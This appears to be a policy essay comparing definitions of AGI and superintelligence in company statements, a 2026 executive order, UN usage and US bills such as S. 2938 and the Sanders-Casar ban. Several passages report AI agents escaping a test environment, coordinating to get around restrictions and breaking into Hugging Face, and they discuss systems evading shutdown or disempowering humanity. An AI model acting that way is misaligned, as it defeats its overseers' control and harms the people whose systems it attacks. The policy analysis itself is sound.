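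Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, avoids the term AGI. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he calls it imprecise and says it has become associated with science fiction and hype. He prefers "powerful AI", which he sums up as a country of geniuses in a data centre. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, could do anything a person can do through a computer, and could work by itself on a task for days or weeks. It would also run as millions of copies, each working perhaps ten to a hundred times as fast as a person.

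Amodei's "powerful AI" still belongs to the form-based family, because he describes it in terms of generality, autonomy and comparison with people. He also includes speed and the number of copies, which most definitions of AGI leave out. Both depend partly on how many computers the owner has, so the same model could be "powerful AI" in a large data centre but not on a single machine. Anthropic has used the term to press for government action. In March 2025 it told the White House that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, and recommended export controls and government testing of models.

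Meta prefers the phrase "personal superintelligence". In a 2025 letter with that title, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence was in sight, but he didn't say what level of ability would count, so the letter offers almost no way to tell whether Meta has built it. Most of the letter is about what people would do with superintelligence, such as pursue their own goals, make things and become better friends. He contrasts this with companies that he says want to direct superintelligence centrally and automate all valuable work. "Personal" therefore describes who would control the system and for what purpose.

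The word helped Meta recruit researchers. A month before the letter, Zuckerberg had gathered the company's AI teams under the name Meta Superintelligence Labs, and he was hiring from competitors with pay packages reportedly worth more than $100 million. Through the name, Meta told these researchers that they would be working on the most ambitious version of the technology, and told shareholders why the researchers cost so much. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, also used the term in its name. It raised $1 billion within about three months with no product for sale, so investors were almost certainly paying only for the founders' reputations and the goal.

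Microsoft set up a superintelligence team in November 2025, soon after a new contract with OpenAI allowed it to pursue AGI independently. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, calls the team's goal "humanist superintelligence", by which he means very advanced AI that always serves people, works within limits and isn't highly autonomous. He prefers systems for particular problems, such as "medical superintelligence", which would diagnose and plan treatment better than doctors.

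This changes two parts of the older meaning. Bostrom required superiority in virtually all domains, while Suleyman's medical system needs it in only one. Suleyman also makes service to people part of the definition, whereas Bostrom's definition leaves open whether a superintelligence would serve anyone. A very capable system that escaped human control would therefore not count as a humanist superintelligence. Suleyman's definition makes sense as a statement of what Microsoft wants to build, but it would be a poor way to define what a law should restrict, because the systems that most need restricting would fall outside it.

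### What triggers the companies' safety measures

The companies base their own safety rules on specific dangerous abilities, not on whether someone has declared a model to be AGI. These rules, called safety frameworks, specify when a model needs stronger protection before the company releases it or, in some cases, continues to develop it. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the triggers are abilities such as helping to create biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or automating AI research. Meta and Microsoft published broadly similar frameworks in 2025.

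The two approaches can give opposite answers about the same system. Lark, the imaginary system that writes software as well as the best experts but only equals people at most other desk work, probably isn't AGI under OpenAI's Charter, but its skill with software might put it above a cybersecurity threshold. Conversely, a system could be better than people at bookkeeping, translation, legal drafting and many other paid tasks, and so come close to meeting the Charter's definition, yet be no help to someone trying to make a weapon.

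Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Although its title refers to super intelligence, its measures are meant for every company that trains and deploys "frontier models", according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The internal controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that break into technical systems. Companies can apply all of these measures without deciding whether a model is superintelligent.

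The accord is voluntary, but according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signatories have since agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. An auditor can check whether a company monitors its models for hacking, but the term "Super Intelligence" adds nothing further to check.

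### Executive Order 14434

President Trump explained his preference for the new name at the UN General Assembly on September 22, a week before the accord, saying that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. On the day of the accord, he signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), to change the government's vocabulary.

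Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, which prints the order's full text, presents the change as an attempt to repair the technology's image. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 71 percent of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI, and 73 percent said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. The order gives a different reason. According to its first section, today's technology far exceeds what people envisioned when the term "artificial intelligence" came into use, and frontier systems do more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence. The section says that as these systems improve, they increasingly represent "a new era of Super Intelligence".

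Under the order, federal agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory documents, as far as the law permits. They don't have to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or grants. The executive branch "will not acknowledge" the terms "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in any applicable setting, but the order has no instructions for handling letters that use them.

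The third section defines "Super Intelligence", and the definition has little to do with the first section. Except where other law provides otherwise, the term means anything that already counts as artificial intelligence under 15 U.S.C. § 9401(3). That provision is part of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021, according to Counsel Stack's *FEDERAL · 15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. It covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments to pursue human-defined objectives.

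An email filter that predicts which messages are spam and a program that recommends films both fit this description, so both are now "Super Intelligence" in the official language of the American executive branch. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* gives the usual meaning of superintelligence next to the order's, and the two have almost nothing in common. The order applies a word for the most advanced AI anyone has imagined to nearly all AI, including programs that have been running for decades.

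The immediate legal effect is small. Arnold & Porter advise companies that the order changes no statute, imposes no obligations on private parties and carries no penalty. Mondaq similarly concludes that the new name does not change which technologies federal law covers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary standards for AI, has already announced that it is updating its communications. Government contractors have a practical problem because an agency may prefer "SI" in a proposal that cites a statute containing the term "AI". Arnold & Porter suggest that companies may want to keep the original wording when they cite existing laws and contracts.

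Trump's statements go further than the order. According to Arnold & Porter, he posted on October 8 that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" instead of "Super Intelligence" "THE ENEMY", but he mentioned no penalty. In late November he wrote that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, would soon make "Super Intelligence" mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) explains that the SEC could issue guidance or question companies about their filings. A binding requirement would probably need a formal rulemaking with a cost-benefit analysis, and companies could challenge it under the First Amendment as compelled speech.

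The term also appears in the name of the "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced in October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the group, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Under the order's definition, the group's subject could be any AI, though someone who knew only Bostrom's definition might think it was preparing for machines far beyond human ability.

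### The definition that Congress might receive

The order's definition is provisional. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to send him proposed legislation with a federal definition of "Super Intelligence" that reflects the capabilities in the order's first section. The proposal must assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing definition of artificial intelligence. It must also list the changes other statutes would need and recommend any further executive action.

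The deadline was November 28, 2026. As of December 4, there were no reports that Kratsios had delivered a proposal, and its wording is not public. The lack of reports is weak evidence that he missed the deadline. Arnold & Porter note that the order doesn't say whether the proposal will be made public, so he could have sent it to the President privately and on time.

Kratsios has a difficult drafting problem because the order's first section describes frontier systems and its third section covers everything. If he keeps the existing scope and changes only the name, the law stays the same, but the definition won't reflect the capabilities he is supposed to capture. If he limits "Super Intelligence" to frontier systems, he has to separate them from ordinary software, and the first section offers only phrases such as "amplify human ingenuity", which also describes what a spreadsheet does.

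Replacing the existing definition throughout federal law with a narrow one would also affect the rules that rely on it. According to Mondaq, these include contract requirements, reporting obligations, grant programmes and agency guidance. For example, a program that ranks job applicants is artificial intelligence under the present statute because it makes recommendations. If Congress adopted a definition that covered only the most advanced models, rules that now apply to the program through that statute might no longer do so, even though the program had not changed.

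Mondaq says the administration may instead expand the definition to include frontier technologies. It is unclear what this would add, since a language model generates text by predicting one token at a time and so arguably falls under the existing wording. Mondaq also says the legislative package may try to override state AI laws. If states kept the old terms while Congress adopted a new one with a different scope, a company might have to work out whether the same product was "AI" under California law and "SI" under federal law.

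Only Congress can change the statute, and the midterm elections of November 2026 made that harder for the administration by giving Democrats majorities in both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Some Democrats use the same word for something they want to prohibit. Landes reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari responded to the election result by calling for a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence. Her ban would cover spam filters if it used the order's definition.

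### AGI in American defence policy

Other parts of the American government use "AGI" in a sense closer to its ordinary one. In its 2024 annual report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended racing to AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains and would outdo the sharpest human minds at every task.

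The first half of this definition is close to what many people mean by AGI, and the second is closer to superintelligence. A programme manager would need to know which half to aim for, because the second could take many more years and much more money. The definition was good enough for the commission's purpose, which was to persuade Congress that something important was at stake.

Congress has since put AGI into the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI. The committee's work includes the possible development of AGI and its military consequences. The term's vagueness does little harm here, because the committee can study several versions of AGI and nobody faces a penalty for misjudging which systems are included. In the negotiations over the act for fiscal year 2027, the leaders of both parties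 in the House were backing new restrictions on chip exports, according to Lau and colleagues. Export rules require exact boundaries, but drafters can set them by describing the chips themselves, without mentioning AGI.

### Beijing's words and Washington's

Translation makes the idea of an AGI race harder to assess. The usual Chinese term for AGI is *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The last two words mean "artificial intelligence", while *tongyong* can mean "general" or "in general use". The phrase can refer to a machine with human-like general intelligence or to general-purpose AI, such as a language model that many businesses adapt. The second meaning is close to the EU AI Act's category of general-purpose AI models, whose definition doesn't compare them with humans.

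In April 2023, the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which some translators wrote as "AGI" and others as "general-purpose AI". An American official who read "AGI" could conclude that China's leaders had joined a race to build a machine that surpasses people. The phrase "general-purpose AI" suggests that they had noticed ChatGPT and wanted Chinese companies to build something similar.

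Context helps somewhat. A month after the Politburo meeting, Beijing's city government published measures to promote *tongyong rengong zhineng*. These mostly covered computing power, training data, large models and uses in areas such as medicine and finance, which fits the general-purpose reading. But Beijing also has a research institute with the phrase in its name, and its director, Zhu Songchun, wants to build machines with human-like general intelligence. A translator therefore can't use one English equivalent everywhere. A single sentence in a party announcement may not contain enough information to show which meaning is intended, and its drafters may not have had a sharp distinction in mind.

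The American and Chinese governments also use different names for their AI talks. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the American side announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The American side said both governments had agreed to the new term, "super intelligence". Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the term, without adopting it.

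Different names need not prevent useful talks, since the officials know what they have come to discuss. A written commitment would be more difficult. Suppose the two countries promised to notify each other of serious "superintelligence incidents". The promise would cover serious incidents with any AI system under the American order's definition, but under Bostrom's it would cover none until somebody built a system far better than people at nearly everything, when notification might be too late to be much use.

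### The term at the United Nations

The same ambiguity arose at the UN Security Council on September 23, when Kratsios said that his government would oppose any "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence", according to MeriTalk. He also spoke of sovereign nations that "adopt superintelligence", and of harmful uses that existing law enforcement tools could address. Countries can't adopt a machine that doesn't exist, so he must have been using the word for AI in general. A diplomat who follows debates about AI risk might have understood him to mean a hypothetical and extremely powerful machine, and so missed that he was rejecting a much wider range of international rules.

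UN bodies mostly still use the older term "artificial intelligence". The 2025 General Assembly resolution that created a scientific panel on AI referred to artificial intelligence in the non-military domain and set no threshold of human ability. The ITU discusses AGI alongside existential risk in its governance report, and writes that people usually define AGI as AI that can match or exceed humans across "the full range of cognitive tasks".

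In that sentence, the ITU cites Google DeepMind's paper on levels of AGI. The paper's scale requires only "a wide range" of non-physical tasks, and its lowest grade of AGI requires no more skill than an unskilled person has. AGI had arrived by 2023 under that grade, but it is still in the future under the ITU's wording. The ITU's version fairly summarizes what many people mean by AGI, and it was needed only as a heading for a page of forecasts. But a delegate who copied the sentence and its footnote into a draft treaty would be citing the paper for a much more demanding definition than the one it contains.

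### Researchers, officials and the comparison with humans

Government documents may define AI by comparison with humans more often than researchers do. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2019) compares definitions from policy documents and researchers, using a typology from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook. The typology divides definitions by whether they concern thinking or behaviour, and by whether the standard is human or ideal. "Making computers do things that require intelligence when done by humans" is a definition by human behaviour. A definition by ideal behaviour requires only that the system accomplish its specified goals, even if it does so in a way that no person would.

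Krafft and colleagues ran two surveys of AI researchers in 2019, recruiting mainly through AI mailing lists. In the first, a final sample of 98 researchers rated, on a seven-point scale, whether each of six technologies relied on AI: automated licence plate readers, software that compares police booking photographs, an infrared camera, binoculars, the Roomba vacuum cleaner and Apple's assistant Siri. They could then write their own definition of AI, and they gave their views on harms such as discrimination and existential risk. In the second survey, 86 researchers chose the features they considered most important in a definition and picked a favourite from four example definitions, one of each type. Krafft and colleagues repeated both surveys with researchers they reached through social media and their own professional contacts, 108 for the first and 44 for the second.

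Krafft and colleagues also applied the typology to published policy documents. They found, as Maas notes, that researchers favoured definitions based on technical function, while policymakers favoured definitions based on likeness to humans. They worried that defining AI by its likeness to humans would draw regulators towards hypothetical future machines and away from systems already in use. Earlier research in Seattle had given them reason for concern, because city employees there did not think of licence plate readers or photo-comparison software as AI, although both rely on machine recognition of images. Officials who think of AI this way could administer an AI law without ever applying it to the police department's software.

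The study compares private questionnaire answers with documents that organisations wrote for the public, and that difference may explain some of the gap. The researchers who answered were volunteers, although their demographics roughly matched estimates for the field. The conclusion about hypothetical machines holds less well now than in 2019, because models now match or beat people at many tasks. A definition based on human performance can therefore apply to products that a regulator could examine today.

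Policymakers don't always define AI by comparison with humans. One of the study's example definitions, from the European Commission, describes systems that analyse their environment and act with some autonomy to achieve specific goals, which is a definition by ideal behaviour. The American statute of 2021 is similar, since it refers to predictions, recommendations and decisions without comparing the system's performance with a person's. Executive Order 14434 compares frontier systems with human intelligence to explain why the name should change, but its operative definition uses functional wording from the statute.

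### One word for different systems

Companies and governments both use the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" to explain why a project deserves money, talent or political support. Their working rules usually rely instead on a list of dangerous capabilities or a description of what the software does. The main exception is the promise in OpenAI's Charter to assist a rival, which attaches a real commitment to AGI itself. Nobody has had to apply that promise in public, so its wording is untested.

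The meaning of "AGI" varies a good deal from one user to another, but nearly all uses involve a comparison with human ability. Uses of "superintelligence" no longer have even that in common. The table applies three current meanings of "superintelligence" to three imaginary systems: a spam filter, a program that diagnoses disease better than any doctor but does nothing else, and a machine that outperforms people at almost everything and chooses its own goals.

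| Meaning of "superintelligence" | Spam filter | Diagnosis program | Machine that chooses its own goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's 2014 definition | No | No | Yes |
| Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence" | No | Yes, if it serves people and stays within limits | No, because it is too autonomous |
| Executive Order 14434 | Yes | Yes | Arguably not |

The last entry follows from the statute's reference to "human-defined objectives". A lawyer could argue that people gave the machine its original objectives, and a court might accept that. But if the machine had replaced them with its own, the official American definition of "Super Intelligence" might cover all spam filters but exclude the system Bostrom had in mind.

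Congress can still use the word in another sense, because the order's definition does not apply where other law provides a different one. If Congress banned superintelligence and defined it in the act, that definition would govern the ban. The agency enforcing the ban would then have to write reports in which "Super Intelligence" meant all the AI it used and "superintelligence" meant what the act prohibited.

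## The case for writing AGI or superintelligence into law

Some lawmakers and campaigners want Congress to define "superintelligence" in a statute, mainly because companies already say they are building it. They argue that if a company tells investors and recruits it is pursuing a goal, the public may forbid that goal or require a licence for it, and that a ban has to name what it bans. They also think that waiting for a perfect definition would mean acting too late, and that a definition based on what a system can do will still apply after developers change how they build it.

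### Public consent

The best-known short version of this position is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, which it describes as AI that would far outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, support the Statement. Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who grades AI from "human-competitive" to superintelligent, co-founded the institute.

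Under the Statement, the ban would continue until the public agreed to lift it, even if researchers solved every technical safety problem. So the Statement is partly about who has the authority to decide, and someone who thinks AI is fairly safe could sign it for that reason alone. Senator Bernie Sanders makes the same argument in his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, where he objects to leaving humanity's future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". A limit on computing power doesn't settle who decides, because a company that found a way to build a superintelligence below the limit could do so legally, whatever the public thought.

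Sanders first used the Statement more cautiously. A draft bill from March, published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026), quotes it in the findings, the part of a bill that explains why Congress is acting. The draft's prohibition is a moratorium on building new AI data centres, which it defines by their buildings and equipment, so an inspector could enforce it without deciding what superintelligence is. By September, Sanders had moved the term "superintelligence" from the findings into the prohibition, so anyone enforcing the prohibition would have to decide what the term covers.

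His office also presents the September bill as a way to hold companies to their promises. Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" if their technology outgrew their ability to operate it safely, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. But these promises support a somewhat different law, because they depend on whether a company can keep a system safe, not on how intelligent the system is. A company could build a superintelligence without breaking its promise if it believed it could control the system, but it would have to stop developing a much weaker system that it couldn't control.

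Another difficulty is that companies choose their own terms. Meta specifies no level of ability for its "personal superintelligence", and Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence" excludes systems that escape human control. If Congress banned whatever companies call superintelligence, the companies would use another name. Supporters can reply that this is why a statute needs its own definition. The companies' statements would still be useful as evidence. The September bill also punishes attempts to violate the ban, and a prosecutor could use a mission statement to show what a company was attempting. But that would give companies a good reason to stop publishing such statements, and the public would know less about their plans.

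### Acting before the definition is perfect

The argument about timing depends on how quickly AI might improve once it can do AI research. Casar told reporters that the bill targets "recursive self-improvement", which Common Dreams describes as AI models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. I. J. Good expected this process to produce an intelligence explosion. If it happened quickly, there might be little time between systems that everyone agrees are not superintelligent and systems that everyone agrees are.

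Legislation is slow by comparison. S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days after enactment to set up a testing programme and 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. Congress would then have to debate the plan and pass another law. If a legislature started this process only when superintelligence was clearly imminent, it could easily finish too late.

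Supporters also point out that if Congress bans superintelligence too early, people may wait longer for new medicines and cheaper goods, but Congress can repeal the law, whereas it may be impossible to undo the creation of a system that escapes human control. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who supports the bill in a personal capacity, thinks the "most likely outcome" of current development is an existential catastrophe, according to the Los Angeles Times. Someone who agrees with him will accept a law even if much of its drafting is imprecise.

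Opponents of the bill mostly dispute these probabilities and costs. Trump told the UN that AI will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution and that his government will encourage superintelligence. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that other critics warn that slowing American development would make the country less competitive. If a rival country built the same system a year later, a ban in America alone would have had drawbacks and prevented little. The sponsors try to address this by making international agreements an aim of American policy.

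Even if the supporters are right about the risks, their argument shows only that Congress needs some law soon. It doesn't justify using the word "superintelligence" in that law, or a definition of unlimited breadth. When a definition covers a harmless system, the public loses the system's benefits and gains no safety.

### A definition that doesn't depend on technique

One clear advantage of a definition based on ability, rather than training method or computing power, is that it still applies when the technology changes. Suppose a dangerous system takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, and better methods cut the requirement to a third each year. After three years, the same system would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below a fixed limit of 10²⁵. A ban on systems that exceed people across most domains would still cover it. The ban would also apply if developers replaced language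 models with a different design.

A legal threshold based on human performance gives companies less of the advance certainty that Maas calls ex ante clarity. A company can plan to stay below 10²⁵ operations much more precisely than it can plan to stay below human performance.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre defines the target of a ban more exactly. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he reads AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argues that the danger comes from systems with a high degree of all three. A system with only one or two is usually a tool. For example, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is far better than any biologist at that task but can't do anything else. A self-driving car acts by itself for hours, but only on roads. A chatbot may answer questions on almost any subject, but if it then waits for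 the next question, a person still decides what to do with each answer.

A system with all three properties could take a broad goal, work out the steps in whatever fields they involved, and carry them out. It could therefore replace people instead of helping them. It would also be harder to control, because each step that used to need a human decision gave someone a chance to stop the work.

A legislature could ban the combination of all three properties without banning AlphaFold, and developers would know what to leave out to stay within the law. But autonomy is often easy to add. A programmer can turn a chatbot into an agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, by connecting it to software tools and running it in a loop, without retraining the model. The ban would therefore need to address systems that could easily be given a missing property. Aguirre would also cap the computing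 power used to train and run a model, and use the three properties to decide how strictly the law should treat systems below the caps. For example, developers of systems with a high degree of all three would be liable for harm even if nobody could prove that they were at fault.

### The definition in S. 2938

The definition of artificial superintelligence in S. 2938 resembles Aguirre's account. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill on September 29, 2025. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that exhibits, "or can easily be modified to exhibit", each of three characteristics.

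The first lets software or a device work effectively by itself towards broad goals, "for long stretches of time in open-ended environments". This corresponds to Aguirre's autonomy. The bill doesn't specify how long a long stretch is, so readers from different fields could take it to mean a day or a year.

The second characteristic combines generality and intelligence. The AI must be able to "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks", including decision-making, learning and adaptive behaviour. A system like the imaginary Lark might match people at most tasks and still fail the definition because it doesn't learn on the job.

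The third characteristic is that the AI must enable software to "potentially exhibit the capacity" to change its own functions in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight". So many qualifications would make it very hard for a developer to prove that a system lacked this characteristic. But the clause covers only systems that modify themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. An agent can do that without changing its own functions. S. 2938 deals with such cases separately as a "loss-of-control scenario", which includes a system that operates beyond its intended scope or subverts a shutdown mechanism.

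Developers' duties depend on whether a system is "advanced", meaning that it took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and not on whether it meets the definition of superintelligence. The developer of an advanced system must take part in the government's testing programme and, on request, provide the code, training data and model parameters. A developer that deployed the system without meeting these obligations would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

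"Artificial superintelligence" appears only in the Department of Energy's instructions. The testing programme must help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach superintelligence. If that seems likely, the department must also propose ways to prevent or manage its development, and the bill mentions nationalisation as a possibility. If officials misjudged a system, Congress would get a misleading report, but nobody would face a fine or prison for the mistake, so vague phrases such as "long stretches of time" are tolerable. The bill leaves any ban to a later Congress, which would have several years of test results from the seven-year programme.

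### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar would use the term in an immediate ban. Sanders introduced their bill in the Senate as S. 5493 on September 23, 2026, and Casar introduced it in the House as H.R. 10538 the next day, according to The Standard. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* gives the introduction date as September 3, but that was when the bill was announced. The Senate bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House bill went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Neither had become law by early November.

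The proposed ban would apply to investors as well as AI laboratories. According to *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a report from the Hong Kong news site HK01, nobody could develop, deploy, possess or fund a superintelligence. The ban would also cover systems with "precursor" characteristics, which include evading shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks.

The House bill would impose a temporary pause on "advanced" systems, which it generally defines as those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust this figure every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune an advanced system, or deploy an unreleased one. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually for a particular purpose.) People could apparently keep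 using released models, but read literally, the bill would also stop a developer from retraining one to correct a safety fault, unless it has an exception for this.

After the pause, companies would need the department's authorisation to develop advanced models and its approval to deploy them. *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide) adds that the department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

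Company decision-makers, and individuals who act without a company, could face up to 20 years in prison for recklessly violating certain provisions. Other employees could face a ten-year ban from the industry. A company could lose its authorisation and its assets, and the government could force it to dissolve. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so a prosecutor might need to prove only that an executive knew the system could well turn out to be a superintelligence. The definition therefore matters before a project starts, because it determines which risks an executive has to think about.

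### Would the ban cover models that people already use?

The earlier of the sponsors' two published definitions is very similar to one part of S. 2938. The table compares the Hawley-Blumenthal definition with the summary Sen. Bernie Sanders's office released on September 3 and with the September 23 release, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints.

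| | S. 2938 | Summary of September 3 | Release of September 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance compared with people | Matches or exceeds | Matches or exceeds | Exceeds |
| Breadth | Most domains or tasks | A broad range of domains or tasks | Most domains |
| Must it be autonomous? | Yes | No | No |
| Must it be able to change itself? | Yes, at least potentially | No | No |
| Systems that someone could "easily" modify to qualify | Included | Included | Not mentioned |
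| Other ways to qualify | None | Able to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity | Able to destroy or disempower humanity |
| Main consequence | Reports and policy options for Congress | A ban | A ban |

The first half of the September 3 definition is roughly the second characteristic from S. 2938, with "a broad range" in place of "most". S. 2938 also requires two other characteristics, so a chatbot that matches human performance but can't work by itself for long falls outside its definition. In the summary, matching human performance is enough by itself, and that test now carries a prison sentence.

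Read literally, this test probably covers models that are already on sale. The phrase "match or exceed human cognitive performance" doesn't specify which humans. Google DeepMind's researchers compared ChatGPT with unskilled people when they graded it as an "emerging" AGI in 2023. If a court used the same comparison, the ban would cover that version of ChatGPT. If the court used skilled professionals instead, that version would fall outside the ban, but OpenAI's Astra might not, given that the company's president thinks it could qualify as AGI.

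The modification clause extends the ban to models that could easily be turned into a superintelligence. "Easily" could mean easy for a hobbyist with a laptop or for a company with a thousand engineers. Suppose a model falls slightly short of human performance at most office work, but an ordinary programmer can close the gap in an afternoon by giving it a memory and a web browser. Under the summary, the model would already count as a superintelligence, even if nobody had made the change. If such modifications became easier with time, a legal model could become illegal without its developer changing it. Without the clause, though, a company could sell a nearly finished superintelligence and leave the last step to its customers.

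The introduced bill very probably has the stricter wording. The Associated Press received the bill before its introduction, and its account in the Los Angeles Times describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". The Standard and HK01 also refer to systems that surpass people across most fields. On September 3, before the full text was public, the sponsors' press release referred to systems that "surpass human intelligence", but the summary included systems that only match it. MeriTalk repeated both descriptions in the same article.

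The change to "exceeds" helps less than one might expect, because the choice of comparison group matters at least as much as the choice between "match" and "exceed", and none of these accounts of the bill specifies a group. Suppose someone tests a model in 100 domains of mental work, and it does better than an average adult in 75 of them, better than a typical professional in 35 and better than the best expert in 5. The model exceeds human performance across most domains, and so falls under the ban, only if it is compared with average adults. The Statement on Superintelligence avoids this particular problem by referring to all humans, and its description doesn't come close to covering this model.

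The sponsors also appear to have tightened the second half of the definition. The September 3 summary covers systems that could disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". A court could read "undermining" to cover a lot of ordinary propaganda. The September 23 release mentions only overthrowing the government.

### How supporters can answer

One answer is that developers and officials would mostly rely on the compute threshold from day to day. A developer planning a large model would first work out from its budget whether training will take 10²⁵ operations. If so, it would need the department's permission, and officials would examine the model long before anyone had to argue about superintelligence in court. The form-based term would then serve as an outer limit and give the department a reason for its rules. Without a stated purpose, an official who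 adjusts the threshold each year could not tell whether the new figure was too high or too low.

This answer works for large companies with permits, but less well for developers below the threshold. The ban on superintelligence applies to everyone, however little computing power they use, and these developers would never go through a permit review where they could learn that a project was illegal.

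A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, connects the term to a measurable limit more neatly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI whose superhuman abilities would let it plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that, so the parties would presume that a developer who exceeds the treaty's limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence. Inspectors would count chips and operations instead of measuring intelligence.

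The limits are very low. The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires supervision of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The 400-billion-parameter model, which takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, would be at 36 times the upper limit. MIRI would also restrict research into more efficient training, since better methods could make a dangerous system possible below any fixed limit. These choices make sense only if one shares MIRI's view that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but a government that sees less danger could use the same kind of presumption with a higher limit. Such a presumption would fit a treaty more easily than a criminal law, where the prosecution normally has to prove what the accused intended.

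Supporters can also say that the new department would refine the vague parts. Congress often legislates in general terms and leaves the details to an agency, and this one would have an expert advisory board. According to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026), companies would have to give the department complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, so it would have far better information than Congress does now. However, Wilkins and The Standard describe a power to define or adjust "advanced" AI. An agency that can move the compute threshold can't necessarily decide that "human" means the best human experts. If the sponsors want the department to refine "superintelligence" as well, the bill should expressly give it that power. How much discretion an agency should have over a term with criminal penalties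 is a separate problem.

A bolder answer is that the ban is broad on purpose. A definition is over-inclusive only if it covers systems the law has no reason to restrict, and the sponsors think companies are already losing control of their models. Their main evidence is the attack on Hugging Face, in which over a thousand agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages and coordinated to get around their restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. On this view, the definition should cover the models responsible for the attack.

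But the sponsors' plan is narrower than the September 3 wording read literally. Sanders says it would be irresponsible to let companies make their products "even more advanced", and the pause would freeze development while leaving released models in use. A ban that also required the department to destroy those models would make much of the pause pointless. Tom's Guide, writing for people who use ChatGPT, describes superintelligence as theoretical and contrasts it with today's chatbots. Many voters who support a ban probably understand the term the same way.

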